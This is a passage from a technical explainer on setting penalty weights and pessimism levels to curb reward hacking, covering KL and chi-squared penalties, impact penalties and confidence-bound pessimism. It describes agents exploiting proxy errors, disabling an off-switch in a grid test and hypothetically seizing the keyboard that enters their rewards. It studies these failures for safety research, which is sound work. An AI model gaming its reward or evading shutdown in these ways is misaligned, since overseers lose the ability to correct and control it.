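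A deployer who knows *r* can also use the theorem to choose among agents trained with different coefficients. They can measure each agent's proxy gain and chi-squared divergence, use these to calculate its guaranteed true gain, and keep the agent with the highest guarantee. If no guarantee is positive, they should keep the base policy.

The guarantee is sometimes lower than it needs to be. In the example with *q* = 0.2, the smallest true gain consistent with *r* = 0.8 is 0.24, but the theorem guarantees only 0.23. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train directly against the worst case, using an exact formula for the most damaging reward function. They report better worst-case performance and more stable training than with ORPO.

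### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this for *heavy-tailed* rewards, where the probability of a reward above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. If the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target *M* and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above *M* and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε.

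We can construct such a policy by choosing a very high threshold *t* and raising the probability of a reward above *t* to *c*/*t*. This adds roughly *c* or more to the average reward. Suppose the base policy exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and the penalty has to prevent a gain of *c* = 10 from proxy error. With *t* = 10,000, the agent needs such rewards only once in a thousand actions, which requires a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the base policy. With *t* = 1,000,000, the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the base policy's probability were instead *e*^(−*t*), the same gain would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

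When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy gains almost nothing in true reward because it behaves like the base policy nearly all the time. No positive KL coefficient β prevents this, because the average of *e*^(*R*/β) under the base policy is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

A chi-squared penalty does prevent it in this example. The divergence is about a million at *t* = 10,000 and a hundred million at *t* = 1,000,000, so exploiting more extreme rewards incurs a larger penalty. This protection requires the proxy reward to have finite variance, which the correlation theorem also assumes. If the proxy reward exceeded *t* with probability 1/*t*^1.5 under the base policy, its variance would be infinite, and the chi-squared divergence would also shrink towards zero.

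The same paper has a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If the proxy's error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, the true reward is unbounded, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then the KL-penalized optimum's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Similarly, as *q* shrinks, a quantilizer's true reward keeps rising if the errors are independent of the true reward and sufficiently light-tailed, but it can return to the base policy's average if they are heavy-tailed. In practice, errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

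The researchers tested which case applies to real reward models using one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's rewards and Starling's rewards on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, so both distributions appeared light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards on random tokens were light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

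They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a serious risk for these two models, although the tests measured rewards, not the errors themselves. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. The researchers consider a fixed KL budget particularly risky because an agent that has used up its budget can still increase its proxy reward by making rare hacks more extreme while letting the quality of its other answers fall.

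### Whether any coefficient works

Sometimes a coefficient large enough to make hacking unattractive also makes the desired behaviour unattractive. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four small grids. In each grid, they trained a *safe* policy in a version where hacking was impossible, a *hacking* policy on the observed reward, and a *good* policy on the true reward. They then used the safe policy as the base policy and checked whether any coefficient would rank the good policy first.

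Write *J* for a policy's observed reward and *D* for the divergence of its occupancy measure from the safe policy's. If the hacking policy has the larger divergence, the coefficient must satisfy

$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}}-J_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{hack}}-D_{\text{good}}}\;<\;\beta\;<\;\frac{J_{\text{good}}-J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{good}}}$$

The good policy scores lower than the hacking policy when β is below the lower limit, and lower than the safe policy when β is above the upper limit. For example, suppose the safe, good and hacking policies earn 1, 3 and 10, and the good and hacking policies have divergences of 2 and 4 from the safe policy. Then β must be above 3.5 and below 1, which is impossible. If hacking earned only 4, any β between 0.5 and 1 would work. No coefficient can work when hacking earns more than the good policy and is no further from the safe policy.

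The table shows how many of ten runs had a workable coefficient. "Soft" policies favour actions with higher estimated value, while "greedy" ones take the best action but choose at random 5% of the time.

| Grid | Soft, √χ² | Soft, KL | Greedy, √χ² | Greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Absent Supervisor | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Tomato Watering | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

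In Rocks and Diamonds, a diamond is worth 1 and a rock −1, but the agent can flip a switch that makes each rock appear worth 10. The good policy did not rank first in any run, with any coefficient.

These results are compatible with the correlation theorem, which shows only that a policy with a positive guarantee beats the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any *r* between 0 and 1, there are problems where no policy has a positive guarantee, even though some policy improves on the base policy in both proxy and true reward. This can happen when much of the correlation comes from circumstances the agent doesn't control. For example, a reward model might give high scores to answers to easy questions, which are usually correct, but give good and bad answers to the same question nearly equal scores. It could have a high *r* and still be a poor guide for choosing answers.

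The grid test is also stricter than a deployer may need. It compares only three fixed policies, so another policy might score highest under the penalty and still improve on the safe one. Laidlaw and colleagues' agent did improve considerably on its base policy in their own tomato grid. Opryshko and colleagues also compared the penalty with their own method, which needs initial data free of hacking and discards new experience if learning from it would lead to behaviour that the agent's current estimates rate lower.

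### Proxies learned from limited data

The theorem treats the proxy's errors as fixed, but a learned reward model usually becomes more accurate with more data. Huang and colleagues use the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument to work out how quickly the penalty can shrink as the data grows. If the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base policy is ε, the new policy's average error is at most ε√(1 + χ²), whereas KL divergence gives no comparable limit.

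Their algorithm, *chi-squared preference optimization*, is a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers by treating β ln ρ(*a*) as the reward of answer *a*. The new algorithm uses β(ρ(*a*) + ln ρ(*a*)) instead, which produces the mixed KL and chi-squared penalty described earlier.

Let *C* be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of any policy the developer would like to match. With *n* comparisons, and leaving out constants, the trained model falls short of that policy by at most about

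$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,L}{n}}+\beta C+\frac{L}{\beta n}$$

with probability 1 − δ. *L* is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies divided by δ. The second term is the cost of too much caution, and the third is the cost of overoptimization. A developer who doesn't know *C* can set β in proportion to √(*L*/*n*), so four times as many comparisons justify halving β.

This gives a rate but not a usable number. The omitted constants grow exponentially with the range of the true reward. For a range of 5, the recommended β includes a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Huang and colleagues also say it is unclear how to find the best β from data, because the best value depends on the unknown true reward.

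They illustrate the advantage over DPO with four possible answers. An ordinary answer has a base probability of one half and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have a base probability of 1/(2*n*), with true rewards of 1 and 0. The fourth answer has a true reward of 0. The *n* comparisons may well include neither rare answer, so the reward model can easily confuse the two.

If it does, and *n* = 100, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time and earns 0.20, less than the base policy's 0.255. Under the mixed penalty with the same β, the optimal policy gives that answer only 3% of the time and earns 0.47. With the best KL coefficient, about 0.22, the policy earns 0.42. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which every KL coefficient does badly.

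A developer can apply a chi-squared penalty without training the model again, an approach known as *inference-time pessimism*. With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the best density ratio is

$$\rho(a)=\frac{\max(R(a)-t,\,0)}{\beta},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}[\max(R(a)-t,\,0)]=\beta$$

The system draws many answers from the base policy, finds the cutoff *t* from their scores, and accepts an answer with probability proportional to ρ. Drawing more answers makes the result more accurate but not more extreme, whereas in best-of-*n* the cap on the density ratio grows with *n*. The equation for *t* is the same as for the best quantile size, with β in place of the average hidden cost *k*. Unlike the quantilizer, which treats all answers above the cutoff equally, this method favours those with higher scores.

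Whether a quantilizer or the chi-squared method gives the better guarantee depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes. Suppose proxy scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the proxy overestimates every answer by 0.1. Then both *k* and the root mean square error are 0.1. The best quantilizer guarantees an expected true reward of 0.55, while the chi-squared method guarantees 0.69 by keeping the top 31% of answers (β = 0.048). Now suppose the proxy is exact except for a one-in-a-million answer that does 1,000 units of harm. The average hidden cost is only 0.001, and a quantilizer guarantees 0.96. But the root mean square error is 1, as large as the whole range of scores, so the chi-squared method guarantees nothing useful.

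## Choosing the weight of an impact penalty

A designer can calculate a quantile size or a chi-squared coefficient from measurements of the base policy. An impact penalty doesn't use a base policy, so the designer has to decide how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of impact, even though reward and impact are on unrelated scales.

### The units of λ

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for each crate it delivers, and the impact penalty has a weight λ of 0.5. If the designer changes the reward to 100 per crate, the same λ will barely restrain the robot. Turner and colleagues prove that if the designer multiplies the main reward by any positive number, multiplying λ by the same number keeps the agent's behaviour unchanged.

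The units of the auxiliary rewards are just as arbitrary, but the denominator in attainable utility preservation (AUP) cancels them. If the robot could collect 200 of an auxiliary reward after doing nothing but only 180 after shoving a crate, the shove has an impact of 20/200, or 0.1. Multiplying the auxiliary reward by ten gives 200/2,000, which is still 0.1.

However, this division doesn't cancel a constant added to the auxiliary reward. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, an extra 1 at every step adds 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 to both totals. The impact of the shove falls to 20/450, or 0.044, even though the same behaviour still maximizes the auxiliary reward. Dividing by the impact of a mild action instead removes this problem, because constants cancel in both the numerator and the denominator. It also makes λ easier to interpret. If the mild action is nudging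 a crate, λ = 0.1 means that the robot will accept up to ten nudges' worth of impact to earn a reward of 1, though the designer still has to decide whether that is too much.

Some versions of the penalty omit this division. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) averages the changes across the auxiliary rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adds up the changes and allows any numerical scores in place of auxiliary rewards. If 30 auxiliary totals all fall from 200 to 180, the impact is 0.1 as a fraction, 20 as an average and 600 as a sum. In this example, a weight of 0.67 on the fraction gives about the same penalty as a weight of 0.0034 on the average or 0.00011 on the sum.

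### The switching threshold

Call the proxy reward that an action earns beyond what the baseline action would earn its *gain*. The baseline action has no impact by definition, so the agent prefers action *a* to it when

$$\text{gain}(a)-\lambda\,\text{Impact}(a)>0,\qquad\text{i.e. when}\qquad \lambda<\frac{\text{gain}(a)}{\text{Impact}(a)}$$

The ratio on the right is the action's switching threshold. The same formula applies to a multi-step plan if the designer uses the plan's total discounted gain and impact. In the early AUP grids, reaching the goal had a gain of 1 and an impact of 1, which is why no agent finished when λ was above 1.

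Overman and Bayati show that once λ reaches the highest threshold of any action in any situation, the agent always takes the baseline action. This result holds only if every other action has some measured impact, because an action with a positive gain and no measured impact scores higher than the baseline at every λ, however harmful it is.

To prevent harm, the designer only needs λ to reach the thresholds of the harmful actions. Suppose every harmful action has an impact of at least κ, and no action has a gain above *B*. A harmful action's penalized score can then exceed the baseline's by at most *B* − λκ, which is zero or less when

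$$\lambda\ge\frac{B}{\kappa}$$

If ties go to the baseline, any such λ is safe. With *B* = 10 and κ = 4, for example, the designer would set λ to 2.5.

The designer can derive λ this way only if they know *B* and κ. A limit on the proxy reward gives a value for *B*. Without one, *B* can grow as the agent gets better at finding high-scoring actions. κ is harder to establish because it depends on the harmful action with the lowest measured impact. If one harmful action has a measured impact of only 0.01, λ must be 1,000.

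Errors in the auxiliary scores raise the required λ further. If they add up to at most ε for any one action, the measured impact can be wrong by up to 2ε, because the scores for both the action and the baseline may be wrong. Overman and Bayati's bound then becomes *B*/(κ − 2ε), where κ is the smallest impact that error-free scores would give. In the example, ε = 1 raises λ from 2.5 to 5, and at ε = 2 the bound gives no safe value.

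A designer may be willing to tolerate small harms. If an action's impact is always at least *c* times the harm it does, a weight of *B*/(*ch*) prevents every harm of size *h* or more. With *B* = 10 and *c* = 2, a weight of 5 prevents harms of 1 or more, and a weight of 50 prevents harms of 0.1 or more.

All of these guarantees assume that the baseline action is harmless. Doing nothing may be harmless for a warehouse robot, but a self-driving car that stopped steering on a motorway would crash.

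The rule can also be much stricter than necessary, because *B* and κ may come from different actions. Suppose one harmful action has a gain of 10 and an impact of 20, another has a gain of 1 and an impact of 4, and a useful action has a gain of 2 and an impact of 1. The rule again gives λ = 2.5, at which the agent does nothing. The harmful actions have thresholds of only 0.5 and 0.25, while the useful action's is 2, so any λ from 0.5 up to, but not including, 2 would make the agent take the useful action.

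### When no weight works

Suppose the agent can choose between a harmful action with a gain of 10 and an impact of 2, a useful action with a gain of 2 and an impact of 1, and doing nothing.

| λ | Harmful action's score | Useful action's score | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | Harmful action |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | Harmful action |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | Harmful action |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | Harmful action |
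| 5 | 0 | −3 | Nothing |
| 6 | −2 | −4 | Nothing |

The agent takes the harmful action when λ is below 5 and does nothing when λ is 5 or higher. It never takes the useful action, even though the impact measure correctly assigns the harmful action twice as much impact.

For λ to prevent harm in situations where no useful action is available, it must be at least as high as the harmful action's threshold. For the agent to do anything useful, λ must be below the useful action's threshold. A workable weight therefore has to satisfy

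$$\frac{\text{gain}_{\text{harmful}}}{\text{Impact}_{\text{harmful}}}\;\le\;\lambda\;<\;\frac{\text{gain}_{\text{useful}}}{\text{Impact}_{\text{useful}}}$$

A suitable λ exists only if the useful action has a higher ratio of gain to impact than every harmful action. A designer can check this without knowing the units of gain or impact. If a harmful action can gain up to five times as much as the useful one, it must have more than five times the impact. In the table it has only twice the impact, so no λ is suitable.

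The designer can change the reward instead. If gains above 3 count as 3, the harmful action's threshold falls from 5 to 1.5, and any λ that is at least 1.5 and less than 2 works. Asking the warehouse robot for only one crate, as suggested for quantilizers, has the same effect. The designer can also improve the impact measure until it gives the harmful action an impact above 5.

A fixed limit on impact would also work here. A limit of 1.5 rules out the harmful action, and the agent takes the useful one because it has the highest gain of the remaining actions. However, the designer has to know roughly how much impact the useful action needs. The agent may also use its whole allowance for a tiny extra gain, which a penalty would discourage.

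### Lowering λ in steps

A designer who doesn't know the thresholds can follow Turner and colleagues' suggestion of lowering λ from a high value until the agent is useful. This is safe only if useful plans appear before harmful ones and each reduction is small enough not to skip the range of λ where the agent is useful but not harmful. In the earlier example with two harmful actions, the agent takes the useful action when λ is between 0.42 and 2. Repeatedly halving λ from 8 reaches this range at 1, but cutting it from 3 to 0.3 skips the range and produces a harmful action. In the table's example, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to causing harm, however small the reductions are.

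### Experiments with fixed weights

The first AUP experiments, from 2019, used five small grids and a default λ of 0.67. Turner and colleagues varied λ and recorded whether the agent completed its task and whether it caused the side effect that each grid was designed to test. At low discount factors, ordinary movement changed the auxiliary totals enough to incur a substantial penalty, so a λ chosen at one discount factor may be too strict at another.

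At the default settings, an agent that learned by trial and error got the best possible result in four of the five grids. In the fifth, the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch, and the best result was to leave the switch alone. It left the switch alone only when the weight λ was above 1, but at those values it would never reach the goal in the other grids, so no single weight was right for all five.

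The problem was that the agent measured impact by comparing disabling the switch with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. On an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on, these options differ by only 1, while the difference between staying on and being switched off would be up to 250. A version that looked nine steps ahead got the best result in all five grids with λ still at 0.67.

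The grid where the agent could push a crate into a corner was also an easy test of λ, because the agent lost very little reward by avoiding the side effect. At a discount factor of 0.996, a detour of two extra steps reduces a reward of 1 by only about 0.008. A moderate penalty can outweigh that difference and still leave the goal worth reaching. A suitable weight would be harder to find in a task where causing harm earns much more than avoiding it.

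The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die. Turner and colleagues rewarded the agent for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and separately measured how much it disturbed green patterns, which did not affect its reward. They raised λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 over the last 3.9 million of 5 million training steps. With a large λ from the start, an agent may settle on doing nothing before it learns to do the task without side effects. Raising λ gradually suits a simulator, where side effects early in training harm nobody.

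They tuned their settings on one task and used the same settings on all four. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without an impact penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns (used for tuning) | Higher | 28% |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
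| Building, with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, but least on the two where the agent had to avoid more green cells or remove red ones. These results don't show whether a different λ would have done better there, because the researchers varied λ only on the tuning task. They tried final values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more conservative at 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving. They didn't try final values between 0 and 0.1, so it is unclear how far a designer could lower λ before most of the side effects returned.

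Tuning λ this way also requires a measure of harm. The SafeLife researchers knew which side effect to avoid, disturbing green cells, but designers use impact penalties largely because they can't list every side effect in advance. They could tune λ on known harms and hope that it also prevents others. This is more likely to work if the known and unknown harms have similar ratios of gain to measured impact.

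When the risk changes over time, a fixed weight can reduce reward while preventing little extra harm. In a more recent test by Overman and Bayati, an agent crosses a 10-by-12 grid inhabited by eight species, which are abundant in summer and sparse in winter, and causes harm by entering an occupied cell. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent caused harm on 22.5% of steps and earned a total reward of 62. A version that adjusted λ automatically after observing harm caused harm on 22.9% of steps but earned 70.

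In a 70-step winter run, the agent with the fixed weight once waited for 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 cells, compared with 36 for the adjusting agent. In a summer run, the fixed-weight agent again waited longer but did more harm, a total of 88 compared with 61. These are single runs in a small simulation, but the summer result suggests that a designer shouldn't take an agent's inactivity as evidence that λ is high enough.

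## Deriving the pessimism level from confidence bounds

Designers who use pessimism can calculate how cautious the agent should be from the amount of data it has. They choose a failure probability δ, work out how far off the agent's estimates might be, and have it act on the lowest values consistent with the data. Pessimism therefore appears to be the most principled of the four methods.

### From a failure probability to a margin

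Suppose an agent learns from records of past actions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and estimates an action's average reward from *n* independent records. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, says that the estimate is too high by *w* or more with probability at most *e*^(−2*nw*²). Setting this equal to δ gives the margin

$$w=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

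With 100 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.12. If the recorded rewards average 0.70, the lower bound on the true average is 0.58.

An agent that compares many actions needs a wider margin, because it looks for high estimates and some will be high only by luck. If the designer allows each of *m* estimates to fail with probability δ/*m*, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The formula then has ln(*m*/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). With δ = 0.05, the margin for 1,000 actions with 100 records each is 0.22. Reducing δ to 0.001 widens the margin only to 0.26, whereas collecting four times as many records halves it.

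Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain that an agent that trusts its estimates without subtracting a margin may choose an action only because that action has few records and happened to do well in them. Suppose 1,000 bad actions have a true average of 0 and one record each, while one good action has a true average of 1 and 100 records. If the noise in each record is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking bad action will have an estimate of about 3.2, and the agent will choose it. At δ = 0.05, the margin is about 4.5 with one record and 0.45 with 100. The best-looking bad action then has a lower bound of about −1.2 and the good action one of about 0.55, so a pessimistic agent chooses the good action.

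The agent also loses little by being cautious if the best action has plenty of records. When every estimate is within its margin in both directions, the best action's lower bound is at most two margins below its true value. The chosen action has a lower bound at least as high, and its true value is higher still. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the *best* action, however uncertain the others are. (Covering errors in both directions changes ln(*m*/δ) to ln(2*m*/δ).)

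Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how much the rewards vary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes penalties based on it as overly pessimistic compared with variance-dependent penalties based on Bernstein's inequality. For an action that succeeds 99% of the time, with 100 records and a known variance, switching to Bernstein's inequality reduces the margin from 0.12 to 0.03.

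### Pessimism over many steps

Jin and colleagues extend the method to tasks with several steps in *pessimistic value iteration*. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each action in each state, it adds the estimated immediate reward to the estimated value of what follows and subtracts a penalty Γ:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big]-\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

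Here *h* is the step and *s*′ is the next state. The algorithm limits the result to the range of possible values, picks the action with the highest one, and uses that value when it moves back a step. The penalty must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it covers the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. The resulting policy then falls short of the best policy π* by at most

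$$2\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

This average covers only the states and actions that the best policy would encounter, so gaps in the data elsewhere don't weaken the guarantee. If a task has ten steps and the penalty is 0.05 at each step of the best policy's route, the agent loses at most 1 out of a possible 10.

For environments where rewards and transitions depend linearly on *d* known features, Jin and colleagues set the penalty to the statistical uncertainty of the prediction, as in a linear regression, multiplied by *c d H* √ln(2*dHK*/δ) for a task of *H* steps and *K* recorded episodes. The theorem doesn't specify the constant *c*. With *c* = 1, 100 features, 20 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 9,000. If the features have unit length and the records cover them evenly, the uncertainty is about 0.1, so the penalty is about 900 at every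 step, but the agent can earn at most 20 in the whole task. Every estimate therefore falls below zero, the algorithm raises them all to zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another.

Subtracting a separate worst case at every step can be too cautious, because the errors it allows for may not be consistent with one another. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead consider whole *value functions*, each of which assigns a long-run value to every state and action. For each policy, their method keeps the value functions that fit the recorded rewards and transitions to within a tolerance. It finds the lowest value that any of them gives the policy at the starting state, and chooses the policy for which this value is highest. The tolerance on the squared error is

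$$\frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$$

*V*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible value, |𝓕| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, and ε_𝓕 measures how far the candidates are from containing the truth. With *V*ₘₐₓ = 1, a million candidates of each kind, δ = 0.05 and ε_𝓕 = 0, 10,000 records give a tolerance of 0.43, which allows typical errors of about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing these errors to 0.1 would take about 426,000 records.

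The designer also has to know ε_𝓕, and Xie and colleagues leave the case of an unknown ε_𝓕 to future work. Their more practical algorithm replaces the tolerance with a coefficient on the error. *OPRIDE* (2026), which learns from recorded preferences, still uses Bellman-consistent pessimism as its basic algorithm.

### Ambiguity sets that shrink with data

In a *robust Markov decision process*, the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities in an ambiguity set. For each state and action, the set contains every distribution over next states that is close enough to the recorded frequencies. If the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, a standard radius is

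$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}$$

where *n*(*s*,*a*) is the number of records of that action in that state, and |𝓢| and |𝓐| are the numbers of states and actions. In a grid with 25 squares and four moves, δ = 0.1 and 100 records give a radius of 0.71. With 12 records or fewer the radius exceeds 2, the largest distance possible, so the set contains every distribution.

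*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) tested a robust planner on a grid of this size. The planner learned to stay in the middle, where it had the most data, and ignored the goal. On average, it did worse than an agent that treated its estimates as correct.

*Distributionally robust optimization* applies the same idea when the distribution of outcomes is uncertain. Suppose the ambiguity set contains every distribution whose chi-squared divergence from the recorded rewards is at most *D*. For small *D*, the lowest average reward in the set is the recorded average minus √*D* standard deviations, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Choosing *D* = 1.645²/*n* makes this the usual 95% lower confidence bound for large samples. With 100 records and a standard deviation of 0.5, *D* is 0.027 and the margin is 0.08. A KL penalty also implies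 an ambiguity set, but the size of that set depends on β rather than on the amount of data and δ.

### Falling back on the base policy

In Laroche and colleagues' own method, *baseline bootstrapping*, the designer sets a threshold *N*. If an action has fewer than *N* records in some state, the agent takes it there exactly as often as the base policy did. The agent gives all the remaining probability to whichever action with at least *N* records has the highest estimated value.

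Suppose that in 100 visits to a junction, a warehouse robot's base policy turned left 75 times, turned right 20 times and reversed 5 times. With a threshold of 20, the robot would keep reversing 5% of the time and take whichever turn looked better the other 95%.

The aim is a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is worse than the base policy by no more than a tolerated loss ζ. The theorem guarantees

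$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}-(\text{estimated improvement})$$

where the last term is how much better than the base policy the new policy appears to be in the records. On the 25-square grid, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and no estimated improvement, a tolerated loss of 0.1 requires a threshold of about 32 million. The best policy on that grid scores 0.6 and the base policy 0.4. Even with an estimated improvement of 0.2, the threshold would be about 3.5 million.

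Laroche and colleagues tested thresholds such as 5, 10 and 20. They trained policies on 100,000 randomly generated sets of records and measured the average performance of the worst 1%. Ordinary learning fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from large sets, because the base policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice. Bootstrapped agents almost always matched or beat the base policy on the grid, with a slight exception when the threshold was low and there were only ten recorded trajectories. A variant that can make poorly recorded actions less likely, but never more likely, has no safety guarantee, but it was safer than the guaranteed version in these experiments and did better in most of them. The results support falling back on the base policy, but not the theorem's way of setting the threshold.

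Later work has narrowed this gap only slightly. *More for Less* (2023) derives lower thresholds, but for an environment with 100 states they still require over 10 million records of every action in every state, which the paper describes as infeasible in practice. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the cutoff with a gradual limit on how much the policy may change where estimates are uncertain. It called the method provably safe, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) showed that the 2019 algorithms are not and proposed a version that is. Experiments in the 2022 paper suggest that the guarantees help only with huge amounts of data.

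### Events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter prove a guarantee for their pessimistic agent in environments too complex for it to count visits to each state. To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero.

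Let ε be the share of posterior probability that the agent leaves out of its ambiguity set, so that ε = 0.05 for a 95% pessimistic agent. For an event *E* that has never happened, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{w_E}$$

where *w*_*E* is the prior probability that the agent gives to a doctored version of the true world. The doctored world is identical to the true one until *E* happens, after which all rewards are zero forever.

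Until *E* happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If ε is small enough, the doctored model stays in the ambiguity set, and the worst-case value of causing *E* is zero. The agent then either chooses something with a positive worst-case value or defers to the mentor. The bound allows for misleading evidence that temporarily makes both models improbable.

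The guarantee covers catastrophes that the designers can't describe and that nobody would recognize immediately. It requires the agent's model class to contain both the true world and the doctored one. It doesn't stop the mentor from causing *E*, or the agent from repeating it afterwards.

However, a 95% pessimistic agent does not have a 5% chance of failure. If *w*_*E* is one in a billion, its bound is 50 million, which is too large to limit a probability. A bound of 1% would require ε = 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of mentor-led experience can greatly increase the probability the agent gives to the true world. But this doesn't change the probability of the doctored world relative to the true one. If the prior favours simple models, this ratio depends on how complicated *E* is to specify, so a designer who can't describe *E* can't calculate the ratio.

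Such a prior also keeps the agent from being paralysed, because it gives more complex models less probability. Almost any action is unprecedented if described in enough detail, such as moving a particular crate at 10:42 on a particular Tuesday. But models in which an event that specific destroys all future reward are very improbable, so the agent can usually ignore them.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring approaches zero. They give no bound on how long this takes, and none is known for environments this general. The pessimism level doesn't control how closely the agent copies the mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent eventually chooses the larger reward more than half the time, whatever its pessimism level.

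The agent is computationally feasible only with very simple model classes. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) has a more practical rule, which draws *N* models from the agent's beliefs and uses the *k*-th lowest of their values at each step. With *N* = 10 and *k* = 2, on average, about 18% of the agent's belief is in models that give a lower value than the one used.

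### Confidence in the wrong reward

More data shrink all of these margins but may not reduce the proxy's errors. Suppose an agent on the grid from the earlier examples doesn't know that rewards there are constant, and uses Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 to compare the three kinds of tile. Its records come from the base policy, with 1% from the corrupt tile and 9% from goal tiles. With 5,000 records, the lower bounds are 0.80 for the corrupt tile and 0.83 for goal tiles, so the agent goes to a goal tile. With 20,000 records, the bounds are 0.90 and 0.87. The agent now goes to the corrupt tile, where the true reward is 0, because the extra data have made it more confident about what the faulty sensor shows.

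Jin and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the recorded rewards and transitions come from the environment they want the agent to do well in. They call this assumption minimal. That is reasonable for a theory of learning from limited data, but it leaves out the possibility that the proxy is wrong.

Developers who learn the reward from human judgements can add a margin to allow for having too few judgements. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) explains that setting this margin is harder than with recorded rewards, because errors in the learned reward carry over into planning. It still derives a penalty that makes the agent's shortfall shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. Huang and colleagues suggest that measuring uncertainty about the reward efficiently may be the greatest barrier to using pessimism in language models. Their guarantee assumes that people's choices follow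 the true reward, apart from random noise. It would not cover labellers who consistently preferred copied sentences, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers may have done.

An agent can allow for this kind of error if its ambiguity set includes different hypotheses about what the reward measures. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator who types in the agent's rewards. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard, and in another, it is how satisfied the operators are. An agent that considers both would expect little from seizing the keyboard, since that would not satisfy the operators. Cohen and Hutter present this argument informally and warn against relying on it. If both hypotheses fit all the data so far, the prior alone determines their relative weight, and therefore the pessimism level needed to include the second one.

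### What δ means after tuning

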